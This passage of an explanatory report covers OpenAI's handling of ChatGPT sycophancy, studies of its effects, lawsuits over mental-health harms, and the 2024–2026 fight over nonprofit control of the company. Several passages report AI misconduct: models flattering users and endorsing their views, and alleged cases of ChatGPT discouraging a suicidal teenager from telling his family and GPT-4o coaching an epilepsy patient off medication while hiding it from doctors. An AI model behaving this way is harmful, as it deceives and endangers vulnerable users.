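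OpenAI has since concentrated on users in distress. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update that, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), reduced unsatisfactory answers in conversations with these users by 65–80%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm over long simulated conversations, but no sycophancy score. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a test for emotional reliance would not catch a model that praises a hopeless business plan. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally, but without a published score, outsiders cannot tell whether the gains of 2025 have lasted.

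In August 2026 OpenAI faced a decision somewhat like the one in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for ChatGPT's new everyday models, shows that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. On this deliberately difficult test, 90.1% of its messages complied with policy, down from 96.7%. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad answers.

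Unlike in 2025, OpenAI published the bad result, and its trials looked for harmful answers instead of just asking what users liked. Still, a decline on this kind of test did not block the launch. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring the model and look into why the two kinds of test gave conflicting results.

The card is a sign of progress on communication, since OpenAI had launched the April 2025 update with release notes that it later called inadequate. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI also described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. OpenAI introduced that check along with protections against a model with dangerous hacking skills, so the check is weak evidence of how it would treat an overly agreeable chatbot.

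### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some paying users objected that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, and OpenAI restored it for them. Some users told the Times that losing the old model felt like losing a friend. OpenAI had learned in April that users' preferences can be a poor guide, but in this case they also reflected something people valued.

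OpenAI faced commercial pressure to attract users as well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", as it had promised in its first postmortem.

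OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered the warmth and control over tone that people had asked for. It did not cite sycophancy as a reason. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

### What sycophancy does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

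One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The researchers also concluded that anyone can be susceptible, including people who are neither vulnerable nor naive about technology. The study measured people's intentions, so it does not show how many relationships suffered. But it supports OpenAI's diagnosis, because people preferred the advice that left them less willing to make amends, and a thumbs-up button or an A/B test would have recorded only that preference.

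Evidence on serious mental harm is harder to interpret. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often such crises happen or whether ChatGPT caused them. OpenAI's own analysis, after GPT-5's release, found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Some of them would have had these symptoms anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill.

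The trouble began before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. Adam Raine, a California teenager, started talking to ChatGPT about suicide that month and killed himself in April. The Times reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

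Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, though this was not an admission about what caused his death. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* reported in July 2026 that the suit was taking the issue of sycophancy to a jury.

Other families have sued since. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors before she died, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). If a court accepts that account, the advice would be far more serious than the similar medication replies that users posted in April 2025. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026, in separate but coordinated complaints. *Another Week of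 Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims are of the same kinds that states had recently settled with Meta.

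## Why did OpenAI keep nonprofit control, and what did critics still object to?

On 5 May 2025, three days after publishing its longer account of the sycophancy failure, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would continue to control the business, as it had since 2019. OpenAI had dropped its plan, made public just over four months earlier, to end that control.

### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) set out its plan to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside shareholders' interests. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its rights in the old subsidiary for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

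OpenAI's case was mostly about money. It had raised $137 million in cash donations, but in 2019 had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Large companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said investors at that scale wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that nonprofit control did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, investors had reportedly balked at the arrangement since the nonprofit's board briefly fired Altman in November 2023.

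Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" and feared that a well-funded nonprofit occupied with charitable work would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024).

### Who pushed back

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets, were the officials best placed to stop the plan. Both supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked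 OpenAI how it planned to move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, had also sued. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring while the case continued. Musk had also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February. OpenAI called the bid a sham, but it gave critics a figure to cite when they asked what the nonprofit's assets were worth. Musk's rival company, xAI, stood to gain from OpenAI's troubles. Bonta refused to join Musk's suit and in June refused to reconsider, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

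Computerworld reported that twelve former employees filed a court brief in April supporting Musk's side. They called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard" and said it was critical to OpenAI's ability to recruit. OpenAI's lawyers later quoted these passages in the *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) as evidence that the 2019 structure had served the mission well.

A group calling itself Not For Private Gain (2025) made the fullest argument against the plan in an open letter to both attorneys general. Goldman (2025) counted more than 30 experts among the signatories, including nine former OpenAI employees. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart also signed.

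The signatories argued that even a fair price would not justify selling the nonprofit's control. Donors had given money to make AGI safe and beneficial, and a foundation funding hospitals or schools would not serve that purpose, however rich it was. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear development selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

OpenAI's strongest answer was that it had to compete, because a nonprofit in firm control of a laboratory that cannot afford computers has little influence over AGI. The signatories replied that this assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first, and that the nonprofit's legal duty to the public was the main thing that set OpenAI apart from its rivals.

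They also pointed out that simplifying OpenAI's shares does not obviously require ending nonprofit control. OpenAI had said in a court filing that investors could escape commitments or reclaim money if it failed to "simplify its capital structure". Its decision in May supported the critics' point, since it simplified the shares and kept nonprofit control.

### The announcement of 5 May

The new plan from OpenAI (2025) had four main parts:

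- The nonprofit would continue to control the business. Until then it had done so through a management company that it wholly owned, which gave it the power to run the business as well as to choose who ran it. OpenAI did not say what form control would take in the new company.
- The for-profit would become a PBC with the same mission. The old company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. By default, the directors of a Delaware PBC must instead balance its mission against shareholders' interests and those of other people the company affects.
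- The nonprofit would become a "big shareholder". OpenAI gave no figure, but said that independent financial advisers would support the amount.
- Ordinary stock would replace the capped returns of 2019. Altman wrote that the old arrangement had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors.

Only the first part reversed the December plan. OpenAI said its board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and holding "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general. Jennings's office later said more bluntly that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

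A company can issue shares with special voting rights, so the owners who get most of the money do not necessarily choose the directors. The December plan could have left the nonprofit with very valuable shares but no control of the company, while the May plan allowed it to choose the whole board even if it owned only a minority of the company.

The announcement left open how large the nonprofit's stake would be, whether the same people would sit on both boards, and how anyone could enforce the mission. OpenAI also still had to agree on terms with Microsoft, its largest outside investor.

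### The critics' reply and OpenAI's answer

A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the new plan might be a step in the right direction but did not yet protect the mission. It mainly argued that a PBC director elected by the nonprofit has the same legal duties as one elected by investors, and must balance mission and profit. The nonprofit can fire a director who puts profit first, but the replacement faces the same circumstances and duties and may feel bound to make the same choice. The group therefore wanted OpenAI to state in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, that the mission takes priority.

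This is a good argument about what the law would guarantee, but it is weaker as a prediction of what directors would do. Balancing leaves them a lot of discretion, and a nonprofit that cared about the mission could choose directors who gave it great weight.

The group also warned that enforcement would be weaker. Attorneys general oversee charities, but they have little say over how a PBC's board balances its interests. Under Delaware law, only significant shareholders can sue a PBC for neglecting its public benefit, and the group knew of no reported case in which one had. The nonprofit would be a significant shareholder and could sue, but it would be unlikely to do so if its directors also sat on the PBC's board.

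OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on 15 May, formally in response to a different petition that a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had submitted on 9 April. Their letter settled one of the open questions by stating that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company.

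The lawyers described the directors' duties as the same balancing of interests that Not For Private Gain objected to, and did not promise to put the mission first. They also accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" for saying that the nonprofit would lose control. But the petitioners had accurately described the December plan, which was still OpenAI's plan when they wrote.

### The OpenAI Files and the subpoenas

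Critics continued to object after the May announcement. On 18 June two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website that sorts complaints about OpenAI into four categories: restructuring, the chief executive's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. The Tech Oversight Project had also signed the April letter. Fortune (2025) reported that the groups called the site the "most comprehensive collection to date" of documented concerns about the company. Most of its hundreds of sources, such as press reports, legal filings and open letters, were already public, so it is more valuable as a collection than as new evidence.

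The dossier criticised OpenAI for removing the limits on investors' returns as part of its restructuring. It also accused the company of rushing safety testing and letting its safety culture weaken, and questioned whether Altman and some directors had outside business interests that could affect their judgement.

Altman's letter of 5 May confirms the claim that OpenAI was abandoning its profit caps. The further claim that the public would lose by this was still a forecast in June, because the outcome depended on how many shares the nonprofit would get in return, and OpenAI had not yet decided that.

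The claims about Altman's honesty are harder to settle. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) accused him of repeatedly lying to board members. The board removed him in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and he returned within days after nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed him. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct did not require his removal. The public record establishes that the directors lost trust in Altman, but the accusation that he lied rests on the accounts of people who dealt with him.

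OpenAI had answered some of these charges in its May letter. Its lawyers wrote that after Altman's return the company had added five independent directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. They rejected the suggestion that employees had supported Altman for financial reasons. They also said OpenAI's most powerful critics, including Musk, stood to "massively profit" if the company faltered.

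OpenAI pursued that suspicion in the Musk case by sending subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had signed both of the Not For Private Gain letters, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home at dinnertime. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that OpenAI had also asked his group whom it had talked to about the restructuring. Both groups said that Musk did not fund them.

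Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the demands by saying that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. That is a reasonable question to ask a group that intervenes in a lawsuit. Asking for a small nonprofit's contacts with other critics goes well beyond that, and can deter people from speaking to the group even if a court later narrows the demand.

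### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to object. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The table draws mainly on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
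|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Priority of the mission | Always ahead of profit | Directors balance it against profit | Ahead of profit on safety and security; balanced elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
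| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. OpenAI agreed in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the Foundation alone would appoint the PBC's directors for as long as it held those shares. The Foundation's board may give them up. It must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before consenting to certain major changes, including a change of control, but the agreement gives him no veto.

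The attorneys general also secured part of what the critics had asked for in May. On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) stays with the nonprofit, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It is hard to tell how much of this power is new, because the agreement defines it partly by "current practice" and by an unpublished board document from September 2024.

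Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December plan but said it was still contrary to the mission. It objected that the mission comes first only on safety and security, and not in areas such as lobbying. It also pointed out that the PBC's shareholders can, by a two-thirds vote, remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

Its larger worry was that the boards were almost identical. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter would also sit on the PBC's board, to "avoid fragmented governance". When the Foundation's directors judge the PBC's board, they are therefore mostly judging themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's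 dismissal in 2023 is a counterexample, but its quick reversal supports Weissman's broader point.

The financial terms are difficult to judge because OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the old profit caps. The following example uses invented numbers and ignores the nonprofit's small existing stake. If the capped claims of investors and employees came to $500 billion and the business eventually paid out $600 billion, the nonprofit would have received $100 billion under the old rules, compared with $156 billion from a 26% share. If the business paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.5 trillion under the old rules and $520 billion under the new ones. It would receive the same amount under either set of rules if the payout were about $676 billion. The exchange therefore helps the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but leaves it much worse off if AGI brings the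 enormous profits that the caps were meant to capture.

The warrant, a right to additional shares, partly makes up for this. It pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would put the value of today's shares at about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation would get. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution. However, OpenAI measures the price at the end of the 15 years, so reaching the target early earns nothing extra.

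To get Microsoft's consent, OpenAI also gave it roughly 27% of the company and agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services, according to Fortune (2025). In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider. Microsoft's earlier rights to OpenAI's technology had excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free to decide that AGI should not be sold at all. Not For Private Gain called the loss of that option "poignant".

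### Musk's defeat and the position in late 2026

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, break up the for-profit, and make OpenAI and Microsoft hand over up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Ruwitch (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that on 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found after about two hours that he had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

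Musk announced an appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". The jurors answered only the questions about timing, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) noted, and made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Still, Musk's phrase plays down a time limit that exists for good reasons. A separate suit, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market, goes to trial in Texas in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

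The trial gave other critics new grounds to object. During it, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Russell reported in the Sacramento Bee that the coalition later asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. The coalition called the contract evidence of "self-dealing" by senior leaders, which remains an allegation.

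In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing would bring in many more shareholders with no particular interest in the mission, so the Foundation's special shares would matter more.

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as the second director to serve only on its own board. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring. California's version says this should be a "current" director, and Christiano was not a director in October 2025, but even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* counts the condition as met. The Foundation now has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the board of the company they oversee.
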